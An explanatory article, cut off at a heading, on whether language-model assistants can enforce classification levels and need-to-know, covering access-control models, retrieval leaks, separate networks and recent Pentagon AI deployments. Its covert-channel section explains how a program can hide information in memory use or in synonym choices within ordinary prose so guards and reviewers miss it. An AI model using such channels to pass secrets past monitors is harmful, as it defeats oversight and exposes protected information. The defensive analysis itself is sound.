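# Can Language Model Assistants Enforce Classification Levels and Need-to-Know Boundaries?

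## Classification, need-to-know and the guarantee a computer must give

A classification system is the set of rules a government uses to decide who may see which of its secrets. The rules were developed for paper documents, which were stamped, kept in safes and passed between vetted people. Shared computers put many documents and many readers on one machine, and since the 1960s engineers have tried to make the machine stop people from reading documents they aren't allowed to see. Assistants built on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to write answers, summaries and code on request) make this harder, because much of their value comes from drawing on many sources at once. Whether such an assistant can enforce the boundaries between readers depends on exactly where those boundaries are and what counts as enforcing them.

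### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

The United States ranks information by how much its disclosure would damage national security. Its levels, from lowest to highest, are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and only the top three count as classified. Other countries divide the scale differently. The United Kingdom, for example, uses Official, Secret and Top Secret. To read classified material, a person needs a clearance, which the government grants up to a stated level after a background investigation. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981), a US Naval Research Laboratory report, adds that higher clearances require deeper investigations and that all clearances are backed by legal penalties.

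Under the need-to-know rule, a person cleared for an item's level may see it only if their duties require it. For some subjects and sources, the government formalizes this rule by setting up a compartment, a named area within a level that is open only to people on its list. Landwehr's example is a compartment for nuclear weapons, which produces markings such as "Secret, Nuclear". A document can belong to several compartments, and its reader must be admitted to all of them. An item's label consists of its level and its set of compartments, which may be empty. Some documents also carry caveats, which do not correspond to any clearance. One example is Originator Controlled, which requires the originator to approve any further sharing.

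Levels and compartments are recorded, so a computer can look them up and compare them. The rest of need-to-know is a judgement made by whoever holds the document. Landwehr calls the first kind of control mandatory, because the law fixes it, and the second discretionary, which he describes as "imprecise but important". A computer can apply discretionary controls only if somebody has turned the judgement into a list of names. He warned that without such lists, a user can look through everything at or below their clearance without being noticed, which would be hard to do at an open safe. A tool that searches the whole store and answers in plain English makes this browsing even faster.

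### Ana, Ben and four documents

This example shows how the labels work, and the harder cases will use it too. An office keeps four documents in a store used by two analysts, Ana and Ben. Document A is Secret/Iraq, meaning its level is Secret and it belongs to the Iraq compartment. B is Secret/China, C is Top Secret/Iraq, and D is Unclassified with no compartment. Ana has a Top Secret clearance and admission to the Iraq compartment. Ben has a Secret clearance and admission to both the Iraq and China compartments.

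Comparing two labels means comparing both of their parts. For levels a and b, and sets of compartments c and d, Landwehr gives the ordering as

(a, c) ≥ (b, d) if and only if a ≥ b and c ⊇ d

One label dominates another when its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. A person may read a document when their label dominates the document's. Ana can therefore read documents A, C and D. She cannot read B, although her clearance is higher than B requires, because she is not admitted to the China compartment. Ben can read A, B and D but not C.

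Ana has the higher level and Ben has the wider set of compartments, so neither analyst's label dominates the other's, and neither analyst can be called "more cleared".

When material from two documents is combined, the result needs its own label. Sandhu (1993) describes the standard rule in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* and traces it to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning. The combined document gets the higher of the two levels and every compartment from either source.

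(a, c) ⊕ (b, d) = (max(a, b), c ∪ d)

The result is the combined label, the lowest label that dominates both ingredients. Mathematicians call it the join. It comes out the same in whatever order one adds the sources, so a text that draws on ten documents has a definite label just as a text that draws on two has. For the four documents, the pairs work out like this:

| Sources combined | Combined label | Ana may read | Ben may read |
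|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Secret/Iraq, China | No | Yes |
| A and C | Top Secret/Iraq | Yes | No |
| A and D | Secret/Iraq | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | Top Secret/Iraq, China | No | No |
| B and D | Secret/China | No | Yes |
| C and D | Top Secret/Iraq | Yes | No |

Documents B and C each have a reader in the office, but nobody there may read a text that draws on both. A summary of all four documents has the same label, so nobody there may read it either. For a screen that Ana and Ben watch together, the ceiling instead combines the lower of their two levels with only the compartments they share, which gives Secret/Iraq. They can look at A and D.

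The table covers only the label test. Need-to-know can exclude readers who pass that test, but it cannot add any. If Ben's work on Iraq concerns shipping and A concerns tribal politics, the "Yes" beside his name does not establish that he may read A. The combined label is a minimum, because facts can be more sensitive together than any of them is separately.

Real schemes are larger, but most of their possible labels are unused. Four levels and eight compartments allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels. Sandhu reports a lattice of that size that another researcher modelled on common military practice. Only 21 of its labels were in use.

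### No reading up, no writing down

Checking who opens the safe does much to protect paper documents, because a safe and a pencil are passive. Landwehr points out that a program is not. The person who runs it seldom wrote it, and its author may have built it to do something extra.

Sandhu gives an example with three users. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote. Whenever Dick opens the file, the editor secretly copies it and gives Harry permission to read the copy, so Harry gets the contents even though every permission check succeeds. Engineers call a program like this editor a Trojan horse.

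The best-known answer came from two researchers at the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit that does research for the government. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, counted any access as a compromise if the clearance was wrong or the need-to-know was missing. They also set the standard of proof unusually high and asked for "absolute rather than probabilistic determinacy". Landwehr boils the model that now bears their names down to two rules. No user may read information above their clearance (no reading up), and no user may lower the classification of information (no writing down). Sandhu states them for a running program s, a file o and a function λ that gives the label of each:

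s may read o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o)

s may write o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o)

Suppose that Tom and Dick hold Secret clearances and Harry holds none. If Dick's editor runs at Secret, it can open the private file but cannot create anything that Harry can read. If it runs at Unclassified, it cannot open the private file. Either way the Trojan horse fails, even if nobody has discovered it. But if Harry also holds a Secret clearance, the protection is gone, because the rules stop flows between labels and all three men now share one. This is a serious gap for need-to-know, which often has to separate colleagues with the same clearance.

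On Sandhu's account, the second rule binds programs rather than people. A person with a Secret clearance is trusted to leave secrets out of an Unclassified memo, and only has to log in at Unclassified to write it. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* instead justifies the rule by the risk that a person with Top Secret knowledge may let something slip in a Secret document, because the mind holds a "jumble" of secrets that nobody can sort cleanly by level. Sandhu's account seems to describe how governments treat their staff better, since cleared officials write unclassified messages every day. But the jumble is a fair description of a language model with several documents in front of it. An assistant mixes its material much as a mind does, and because it is a program, the trust given to a vetted person does not extend to it.

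If Ana's assistant has read C and she then asks it for a note to Ben that uses only A, the note may not go to him, even if it contains nothing from C. The session is now labelled Top Secret/Iraq, and Ben's label does not dominate that. Ana can open a new session at Secret/Iraq, where the assistant cannot read C, and ask again. Otherwise, an official with the authority to do so must inspect the note and lower its label, which is called a downgrade.

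The rules give little protection if someone can switch them off. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a primer on systems that handle several classification levels at once, says any such system must enforce the restrictions whatever its users or administrators do, and with extremely high reliability.

### The high-water mark

An older scheme raises a session's label as the work goes on. Weissman described it in 1969 in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*. ADEPT-50 ran on an IBM mainframe and, according to Landwehr, was later installed in several Pentagon offices. It kept a running history for each job, starting at the lowest level with no compartments. Whenever the job opened a file, the system added the file's compartments to the history and, if the file's level was higher than the recorded level, raised the recorded level to match. Any new file took its label from the history.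 Weissman called the result the high-water mark, after the ring that a bath leaves on the tub.

If Ben opens D and saves some notes, the notes are labeled Unclassified. If he then opens A and B and starts another file, that file is labeled Secret/Iraq, China, even if it contains nothing classified. Weissman wrote that the rule seldom gives a file too low a label but tends to give too high a label to files that a user creates late in a job.

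A common illustration of the high-water mark uses a dictionary. Someone writing a Confidential paper looks up a word, and the dictionary becomes Confidential. It becomes Secret when a colleague uses it for a Secret report. Then the author of a Top Secret briefing checks a spelling, and nobody with a lower clearance can open the dictionary again. The story fits a stricter variant, in which opening a file changes the file's own label. In Weissman's system, existing files kept their labels, so the dictionary would have stayed Unclassified while the reports' labels rose. The dictionary's label would have risen only if someone had saved an enlarged copy of it during a Secret job.

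Either version produces label creep, in which labels keep rising until little information can be released. AI agents that work through long tasks have the same problem. Landwehr warned that if the system routinely labels things too high, people will routinely downgrade them, and a mistaken or dishonest downgrade will be hard to spot among the many harmless ones. He also found that a job that had read a Secret file could still write to an existing Unclassified file, so a Trojan horse could leak Secret data. The rule against writing down to a lower level prevents this.

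### Covert channels

Even with both rules in force, a program can signal without writing to any file. Sandhu describes a program at Secret that either takes up most of the computer's memory or leaves it free. A program at Unclassified then asks for a large block of memory. If the system refuses, the second program learns one bit, and the two can repeat the exchange as often as they like. This is a covert channel, a way to pass information through something not meant to carry it. Sandhu put the rates of such channels as high as several million bits per second where engineers had made no effort to limit them. He treats covert channels as outside the Bell–LaPadula rules and a matter for engineers who must study the particular machine.

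Information can also be hidden in output that looks harmless. Landwehr mentions a program that hides it in the line spacing of a printout. Ordinary prose can hide far more. Each free choice between two synonyms can carry one bit, so about fifty such choices can specify a point on the Earth's surface to within about a metre. A reader checking the text for secrets would see only an ordinary paragraph on another subject.

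### Noninterference

Covert channels and Trojan horses both suggest that checking who opens which file tests the wrong thing. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed testing for noninterference instead, meaning that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group sees. SRI, the California research institute where they worked, credits the idea with giving military multilevel policies a formal foundation.

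To make this exact, they treat the computer as a machine that starts in a fixed state, takes commands from users one after another, changes state with each command, and shows each user some output. Let w be any sequence of commands, each with the name of the user who gave it. Let view(u, w) be what user u sees after w. Let purge(G, w) be the same sequence with every command from group G struck out. Then group G does not interfere with group G′ if

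view(u, w) = view(u, purge(G, w)) for every sequence w and every user u in G′

One can picture two runs of the machine. In one, everybody works as usual. In the other, the people in G never touched the keyboard. If anyone in G′ could ever tell the two runs apart, the condition fails. Multilevel security becomes a list of such statements: no group may interfere with users whose labels do not dominate its own. (A "user" here can be a session, so Ana at Secret/Iraq counts separately from Ana at Top Secret/Iraq.)

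Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant. Ana, working at Top Secret/Iraq, loads document C and asks about it. Ben then asks what is known about a certain port. A check on file access passes, because Ben never opened C. Noninterference requires that Ben get the same answer he would have gotten if Ana had never used the assistant. The assistant violates this requirement if its answer includes a detail from C. A more cautious answer also violates it, as does a refusal to discuss the port when the assistant would otherwise have discussed it, because Ben can infer from the refusal that the assistant has something about the port to protect. The memory trick fails the same test, because the lower program sees that its request was refused.

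The definition has limits that matter for assistants. It covers only what the machine's description counts as output. Landwehr notes that models of this type treat state changes as instantaneous, so they tend to hide channels that work through timing. The definition also assumes a machine that always responds to the same commands in the same way. Most assistants choose their words partly at random, and for them the natural extension is to require that the probabilities of all possible answers stay the same. Goguen and Meseguer set aside the case in which a reader infers something secret from facts the reader was entitled to see.

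Applied without exception, the condition would also forbid every downgrade, and no government could work like that. The definition therefore lets a policy require that nothing Ana does at Top Secret affects Ben except through one named command, such as a release that follows an official's review. Goguen and Meseguer preferred this to the usual practice of exempting a whole trusted program from the rules, which they thought needlessly dangerous. To show that a system meets its policy, they proposed reasoning command by command from a specification of what each command does, then checking that the code matches the specification.

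### Choosing who gets on the system

Such proofs are hard to produce, but a government can accept weaker ones if it strictly limits who may log in. The options are described by four security modes, each of which sets what every user of a system must have in relation to everything on it.

| Mode | Clearance for the highest level on the system | Admission to every compartment on it | Need-to-know |
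|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | Every user | Every user | For everything |
| System-high | Every user | Every user | For some of it |
| Compartmented | Every user | Only some users | For some of it |
| Multilevel | Only some users | Only some users | For some of it |

If Ana and Ben share a machine that holds all four documents, it runs in multilevel mode, because Ben has no Top Secret clearance. Without C, it runs in compartmented mode, because both analysts have the necessary clearance level but Ana lacks access to the China compartment. Without B as well, only A and D remain, and the machine runs in dedicated mode if both analysts need both documents, or in system-high mode if they don't.

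The mode a machine runs in determines how serious a leak can be. If an assistant on a system-high machine shows Ben something from Ana's files, that is a real breach of need-to-know, but Ben has the clearance for what he saw. On a multilevel machine, the same mistake can reveal a secret to someone without the clearance for it. The officials who accredit a network, or formally approve it for a given use, therefore require much more of software that runs in multilevel mode.

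### Where an assistant can hold a secret

An assistant is built around a model, which consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixes and that are normally the same for every user. When someone asks a question, the surrounding software assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets for this answer, including standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. The model uses its weights and the context to compute how likely each possible next fragment of text is. The software picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

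The other parts add to the context or act on the model's output. Retrieval searches a document store and adds what it finds to the context. Memory keeps notes from earlier sessions and brings them back in later ones. Tools are functions, such as a web search or an e-mail program, that the software runs when the model's output calls for them. An assistant that uses tools over many steps with little supervision is an agent. Apart from the random picks, the model's output depends only on the weights and the context, so any secret in an answer must have come from one of those two.

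Suppose a developer trained the model on document C. Ben asks about Iraq. His context holds only his question, and nobody has opened C, but the answer may still repeat a passage from it. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, the weights are an object like any other. Because they were trained on C, they have the label Top Secret/Iraq, and Ben's session may not use them at all.

Noninterference compares sequences of commands that begin from one fixed starting state. If a model's training was complete before anyone logged in, its weights are part of that state, and removing Ana's commands doesn't change them. A machine could therefore recite C to Ben and still satisfy the original definition. To provide the guarantee a security officer would expect, the comparison has to begin before training and include the training on C among the steps to remove.

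In daily use, trouble is more likely to come from the context. If the retrieval software searches with its own broad permissions instead of Ben's, it can put C in the context of Ben's question. A note that memory saved from Ana's session can get there through a similar error. Once the text is in the context, every word of the answer may depend on it, and no written specification exists for what the weights will do with it. Sandhu's principle for programs that nobody has analysed is to treat every possible flow as a real one. Under that principle, an answer takes the combined label of everything in the context. If Ben's context holds A and B, even a one-line reply about Iraq is labelled Secret/Iraq, China, and Ana is not allowed to see it.

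Finally, people and programs go on to use the output. Ben might save his reply in a folder for Secret/Iraq material because it reads like a note about Iraq. Ana's label passes every check on the folder, so she opens it and reads a sentence based on B. Or Ana's assistant, with C in its context, might search the open internet and include a place name from C in the query. Nobody has sent a document, but information from a Top Secret session has reached an Unclassified system, which the rule against writing down is meant to prevent.

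The kind of protection depends on where along this path engineers intervene. Ordinary software can compare Ben's label with C's before C enters his context, and can block a search query from leaving Ana's session. These system-level safeguards hold whatever the model does, provided that the labels are right and the software works. Instructing or training the model not to reveal C is a model-level safeguard. It is the only safeguard left once C is in Ben's context and the software lets the answer go to his screen.

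## Separate networks and accreditation in government deployments

The surest way to keep document C out of Ben's context is to keep it off every machine Ben can log in to. Governments have done this for decades by running separate networks for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. They now put a separate copy of the model on each network. The copies may have identical weights, but they share no documents, memory or conversations, so an assistant on the Secret network has no Top Secret text to repeat.

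### Air gaps and cross-domain guards

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to any less sensitive network. People carry in new software and documents on disks, ideally after scanning the disks on another machine. The term is also used loosely for classified networks that run over shared cables and rely on strong encryption to keep their traffic separate. In both cases, a program inside the network should have no way to send a message out.

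Some information still has to move between networks. Ana needs news reports on the Top Secret network, and Ben may need a warning based on a Top Secret report. A cross-domain guard is a device that connects two networks at different classification levels and controls what passes between them.

Upward traffic is simpler because the Bell–LaPadula rules allow information to move to a higher classification level. The guard can be a one-way link, called a data diode, with a transmitter on the lower side, a receiver on the upper side and no hardware for a reply. Such a link cannot confirm that a file arrived. A confirmation would be a message from the higher network to the lower one, and a hostile program could leak information by delaying it.

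Before an item moves to a lower network, a guard typically checks its label, compares its format with a fixed template and searches it for forbidden words. A person may also have to read it. If the label is too high for the lower network, releasing the item requires a downgrade.

How much a hostile program can slip past these checks depends on the format. If a form has n fields, each with k permitted values, one message can carry at most

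n × log₂ k bits

A position report with four fields of sixteen possible values each can carry at most 16 bits of information, regardless of who or what wrote it. There is no useful limit on how much free prose can carry, and a list of forbidden words will not catch a message hidden in the choice of synonyms. A guard that is trustworthy for position reports therefore gives much weaker assurance about a summary that an assistant wrote with C in its context.

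Other governments separate their networks in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information Security Manual* requires a cross-domain device between any Secret or Top Secret network and a network in a different security domain. Upward and downward traffic must take separate paths, with independent checks on each, so a fault in one does not necessarily open the other. In November 2025, NATO's communications agency applied the principle to AI by ordering an air-gapped version of Google's cloud for the alliance's joint analysis and training centre.

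### Impact Levels

The US Department of Defense grades cloud services by Impact Level, which sets how sensitive the information on a service may be. The *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*, a slide presentation from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), lists four levels.

| Impact Level | Information the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Information approved for public release |
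| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information and national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is material that isn't classified but that the law still requires officials to protect, such as many personnel records. Impact Level 5 (IL5) is the highest level for unclassified data, and classified work starts at IL6. *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, a guide by the security assessor Coalfire, explains that IL6 data must sit on infrastructure dedicated to classified information, so a provider cannot serve it from its ordinary commercial cloud.

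Recent announcements also mention an Impact Level 7, which the slides do not include. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) associates it with highly restricted data, while Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* notes that the level above IL6 "is not specified". Document C is Top Secret, so it cannot go on an IL6 service. It may belong on an IL7 one, but the public descriptions are not detailed enough to tell.

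DISA authorises individual services, not the companies that sell them, so approval for one Google product does not extend to another. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) sets the provider's requirements, including the legal jurisdiction and location of the data and the separation that each Impact Level demands. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG* (2025) covers the customer's duties, such as choosing the right level and encrypting stored data. Rules of this kind govern where data is held and who runs the machines, so an assistant could run on a service that meets all of them and still show one user's file to another.

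### GenAI.mil

The Department of War's main assistant platform, GenAI.mil, is for unclassified work. It launched on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government as the first model (Department of War, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). Google Cloud (2025) said the product runs on a cloud authorised at IL5 and is intended for 3 million civilian and military personnel.

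Other models took longer. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, which had by then passed one million users, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. The version, ChatGPT Mil, went live on 31 August together with Starshield AI's Grok for Government. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reported that both had cleared IL5. In its launch release, the Department of War said ChatGPT Mil would support unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration.

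GenAI.mil is not meant to hold classified information, so its record cannot show whether an assistant can keep Secret and Top Secret information apart. Need-to-know is still a problem on the platform. A logistics clerk and a personnel officer may both be authorized to use it, but the clerk should not read the disciplinary files the officer handles.

The newer features create more ways for such files to reach other users. ChatGPT Mil includes projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the assistant that a user sets up for a recurring task. According to a release quoted in AFPC's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, Grok for Government has persistent projects and reusable playbooks to "capture and scale institutional knowledge". If the officer builds a playbook from those files and shares it widely, their contents can reach the clerk without leaving IL5. The accreditation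 allows the platform to hold the files, but someone else has to decide who may open the playbook.

### The agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists the same eight, while AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* lists seven, omitting Oracle.

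The list includes both old and new arrangements. OpenAI told AP that its agreement was the one it had announced in March. Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and AP could not tell whether the new agreements changed much for them. NVIDIA and Reflection were new to classified work. Both make models with downloadable weights, which a customer can run on a closed network without a connection to the supplier.

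The department's release describes agreements to deploy, which are weaker evidence than actual deployments. It says the companies will provide resources for both levels, but it does not list which models and versions will run on which network, or when. It also does not explain how an assistant there will search documents, or whether the software will apply each reader's compartments and need-to-know. It contains no measurements of how often such an assistant shows people material they should not see. Most public information about the contract terms comes from unnamed sources, one of whom told AP that a company's agreement called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

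### The removal of Claude

Anthropic's Claude was already on classified networks when the department signed these agreements. Anthropic, the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services had announced in November 2024 that they would bring it to an IL6 environment, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but early in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the department named the company a supply-chain risk, and it set a deadline of late August for removing its products.

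The department missed that deadline. On 10 September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael added that all the work on Maven, a Palantir platform for intelligence analysis, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October an official said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

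The move ended roughly when Michael had predicted, more than a month late, but the details are disputed. Genbeta, relaying a BBC investigation, reports that Claude stayed in Maven after the August deadline and that the military used it until late September, including for operations against Iran. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous former officials and contractors. If they are right, Michael's account of Maven was wrong. Nobody outside the network can check which model was running on it.

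The legal dispute continued after the software was no longer in use. A district judge had ruled against the department in late August, but an appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the appeals court in October to reconsider.

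### What separation guarantees

Suppose the office splits its documents by level. D goes on an unclassified network, A on a Secret network and C on a Top Secret network. Ben has accounts on the first two, and Ana has accounts on all three. Each network has its own copy of the assistant, and no cable or guard connects the networks.

Ana now loads C on the Top Secret network and works on it all day. Ben, on the Secret network, asks about an Iraqi port. What Ben sees depends only on the Secret network's starting state, the commands people gave there and the random picks made there. Removing Ana's Top Secret commands from the record changes neither Ben's answer nor its probabilities, so the arrangement satisfies noninterference.

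The argument for separate networks does not depend on the model's behaviour. It would hold even if the model followed hostile instructions in every document it was given, or if nobody understood how it worked. Separation also blocks the covert channels that file permissions miss, because two programs that share no memory or processor cannot signal to each other through how much of it they use. No instruction to a model or filter on its answers gives nearly as much assurance that classification levels will stay apart.

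The argument rests on premises that a deployment can break. The Secret copy must start without Top Secret information in its weights, so if the department carries out its plan to train models on classified data, those weights will have to stay on networks cleared for that data. Logs and error reports must not flow down to a supplier who serves several networks. Once a guard joins two networks, the guarantee becomes conditional, because Ana's work at Top Secret can then affect Ben, though only through what the guard lets past.

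People can also carry information between networks. Ana can read C and later type a sentence from it into the unclassified assistant. Governments rely on her clearance, her training and the threat of prosecution to prevent this. If she does it anyway, the unclassified network will hold Top Secret text labeled Unclassified, and every later check of that label will pass.

### Need-to-know inside one network

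Document B's Secret level allows it on the Secret network, but B also belongs to the China compartment, and Ana has an account on that network without being admitted to the compartment. Adding B would therefore put the network in compartmented mode. To keep it system-high, the office must either admit Ana to the compartment or put B on a separate network.

Classified networks usually run system-high, and compartments with stricter rules get separate systems. This arrangement keeps a leak between two users from reaching anyone without the clearance, but it doesn't prevent the leak. If Ben's duties don't require A, the air gap around the Secret network doesn't affect whether the assistant shows him a passage from A.

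The best-known failure of this kind is the 2010 leak by Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst with a valid clearance. She copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables from classified systems and gave them to WikiLeaks. Many of the cables had no connection to her duties in Iraq, but she could browse them because her clearance matched the network's classification level. If an assistant had the same broad access, such a user wouldn't need to browse, because the assistant could draw on thousands of cables to answer a single question.

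An office could give each label its own network, but with the 21 labels in use in the military lattice that Sandhu reported, that would mean 21 copies of the assistant and its documents. Someone comparing Iraq material with China material would need to work on the network labelled Secret/Iraq, China. Separate networks would still not enforce need-to-know, because two people on the same compartment's list can have different duties. Enforcing it within a network requires finer controls, such as lists of permitted readers and searches that return only what the user is permitted to read, backed by logs that may expose misuse afterwards.

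### The price of keeping networks apart

Each network needs its own processors, document store, administrators and approvals. Idle processors on the unclassified network cannot be used when the Secret assistant is busy. Replacing a model means repeating the work on every network where it runs, and there is more work when other software depends on the model. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that a former defence official told the BBC that these systems are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integration is painful. The Claude contract ended for political reasons, but any change of supplier would involve the same difficulty.

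Users can also wait a long time for new models. ChatGPT for GenAI.mil launched 203 days after it was announced. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that work on a version fit for CUI began in February, and that in June an OpenAI official still expected deployment in early July. It is unclear how much of the delay came from accreditation, but the wait was long by the department's own standards, since Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week. The lag varies across the department. Michael also said that Maven's users had received newer versions of ChatGPT and preferred them to Claude.

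Some of the lost productivity comes from missing features. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home produced as much as four hours on government systems, though this is one person's impression. The official blamed the lack of programming access to GenAI.mil, the lack of a connection to the inbox and the inability to build agents. The last complaint seems to conflict with the department's count of hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by May. The official and the department may mean different things by "agent", or access may vary between offices. Connecting an assistant to e-mail is a separate decision from isolating its network, and an air gap doesn't rule it out.

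Separating networks unavoidably makes some answers less accurate. Suppose document A reports that a port is open and document C reports that it closed last week. Ben's assistant has only A, so it tells him that the port is open and gives no sign that anything is missing. Even a hint that a higher network held better information would be a leak. Ana's assistant can have both documents because Secret material may move up to the Top Secret network, but Ana cannot simply forward the corrected answer to Ben.

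People who hold high clearances have a reason to do all their work on the highest network, because the assistant has the most information to draw on there. Whatever they write there starts with that network's label and needs a review before it can move down, which leads to label creep across the organisation.

### The Air Force's interest in multilevel security

The US Air Force wants to reduce these losses by holding data at several classification levels on one system. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the service's AI strategy prioritizes automated multilevel security and identifies "data silos" as an obstacle to its use of AI. The change would mean moving from the system-high security mode to the multilevel mode.

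In an article that Collins draws on, Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions writes that most government assistants use retrieval to combine a general-purpose model with an agency's own documents. If the search does not strictly enforce classification levels, it can give the model a document that the analyst is not cleared to read. Wilcom would still prefer a single index that filters documents by their attributes over a separate store for each clearance, because separate stores can lose context and are harder to run. He would also keep the model and its prompts inside the secure network.

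A filter of that kind is a system-level safeguard, but "automated" can also refer to using AI for classification itself. At an industry summit in July 2026, Air Force leaders were due to discuss using AI to advance multilevel security, according to Collins. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the Pentagon is starting a pilot that uses AI to manage classification. If a model assigns the labels or determines what may cross between levels, the software can enforce the model's decisions perfectly and still release a secret because one of those decisions was wrong.

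A multilevel assistant would spare Ben some of the drawbacks of separate networks. He could search everything up to Secret in one place, and a correction to C could reach him as soon as an official had downgraded it. But C would then be on the same machine as his session, and a search that runs with the wrong permissions could show it to him.

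## How information gets its label, and what combining facts does to it

Software keeps document C away from Ben by comparing his label with the document's. If C is a Top Secret report that someone marked Secret/Iraq by mistake, the software lets Ben read it, and nothing unusual appears in the logs. Any safeguard that enforces labels will also enforce incorrect ones, whether it is a guard between two networks or a filter on an assistant's searches.

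### Original and derivative classification

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, sets the US rules for classifying information. Original classification is the first decision that information needs protection, and only officials with delegated authority may make it. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. Information is Confidential if its disclosure is expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official also sets a date or event after which the protection ends.

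Officials write these decisions into security classification guides. A guide for a new radar might list the radar's existence as Unclassified, its range as Secret and a particular way of jamming it as Top Secret. The Department of Defense's current manual for these officials and their guides is *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), which replaced a 2013 version.

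Everyone else classifies derivatively. A person who quotes, paraphrases or summarises classified information carries the label over from the source or looks it up in a guide. Derivative classification requires training but no delegated authority, and it produces far more labels than original classification. An assistant that summarises A for Ben is doing the same kind of work, so someone has to label the summary.

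Derivative classification is easier to automate than original classification, because a reviewer can check the result against a line in a guide. Original classification requires predicting harm. Whether the radar's range is worth protecting may depend on whether a rival has already measured it, which a reviewer can't determine from the document.

### Portion marks

US rules also require a label on each portion of a classified document, usually each paragraph. The author adds an abbreviation, such as (U) for Unclassified or (S) for Secret, and the whole document gets at least the highest label among its portions. Suppose document A has a paragraph marked (U) on a port's published opening hours and another marked (S) on who really controls the port. Ben can copy the first into an unclassified e-mail. Without portion marks, he would have to treat the opening hours as Secret/Iraq or ask an official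 for a downgrade.

Portion marks slow label creep, but they require dozens of decisions instead of one. They help an assistant only if the software picks out the (U) paragraphs before the model reads anything. If the model has both paragraphs in its context, even a sentence about opening hours takes their combined label, Secret/Iraq.

### Missing, inflated and outdated labels

Many documents have no label. Sariçiçek and Dener (2026), in *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, assembled 24,706 historical US diplomatic documents, of which 1,932 had no classification marking and only 192 were marked Unclassified. A missing marking can mean that the text is harmless or that nobody decided how to classify it. Sariçiçek and Dener counted unmarked documents as Unclassified, which is reasonable for an archive of published history. On a live system, the same default would let any user read a secret that nobody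 had marked. Treating every unmarked document as the highest level would instead restrict harmless documents to users with the highest clearance.

Unmarked secrets are common enough that reviewers look for them separately. A briefing by University of Maryland researchers to the US Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB, 2024) includes a step just for finding unmarked nuclear and intelligence information.

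Other labels are too high. The executive order tells officials to choose the lower level when they have significant doubt, but an officer risks punishment for marking a document too low and seldom hears about marking one too high. Errors also come from the guides. A Department of War solicitation attributes inconsistencies and over-classification to manual methods of writing them, and Amack's University of Idaho thesis notes that guides can contradict each other.

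Labels also go out of date, because information can become less sensitive while the marking on an old copy stays the same. *DISC* (Bass, Albanese and Zampieri, 2024) presents a dataset of 2,450 declassified US documents that can store several dated labels for each document. One record, about the release of American hostages in Beirut, was Top Secret in April 1986 and is now Unclassified. A photocopy from 1986 would still be marked Top Secret. Classification guides also go out of date. The Pentagon cut the number of its guides by 15% after a review that drew on 44 parts of the department, described in DoD's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review*.

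Labeling a document too low exposes it to people who should not have it, while labeling it too high makes an assistant less useful. A single over-marked paragraph can raise the label of every answer that draws on it.

### The ACME pilot

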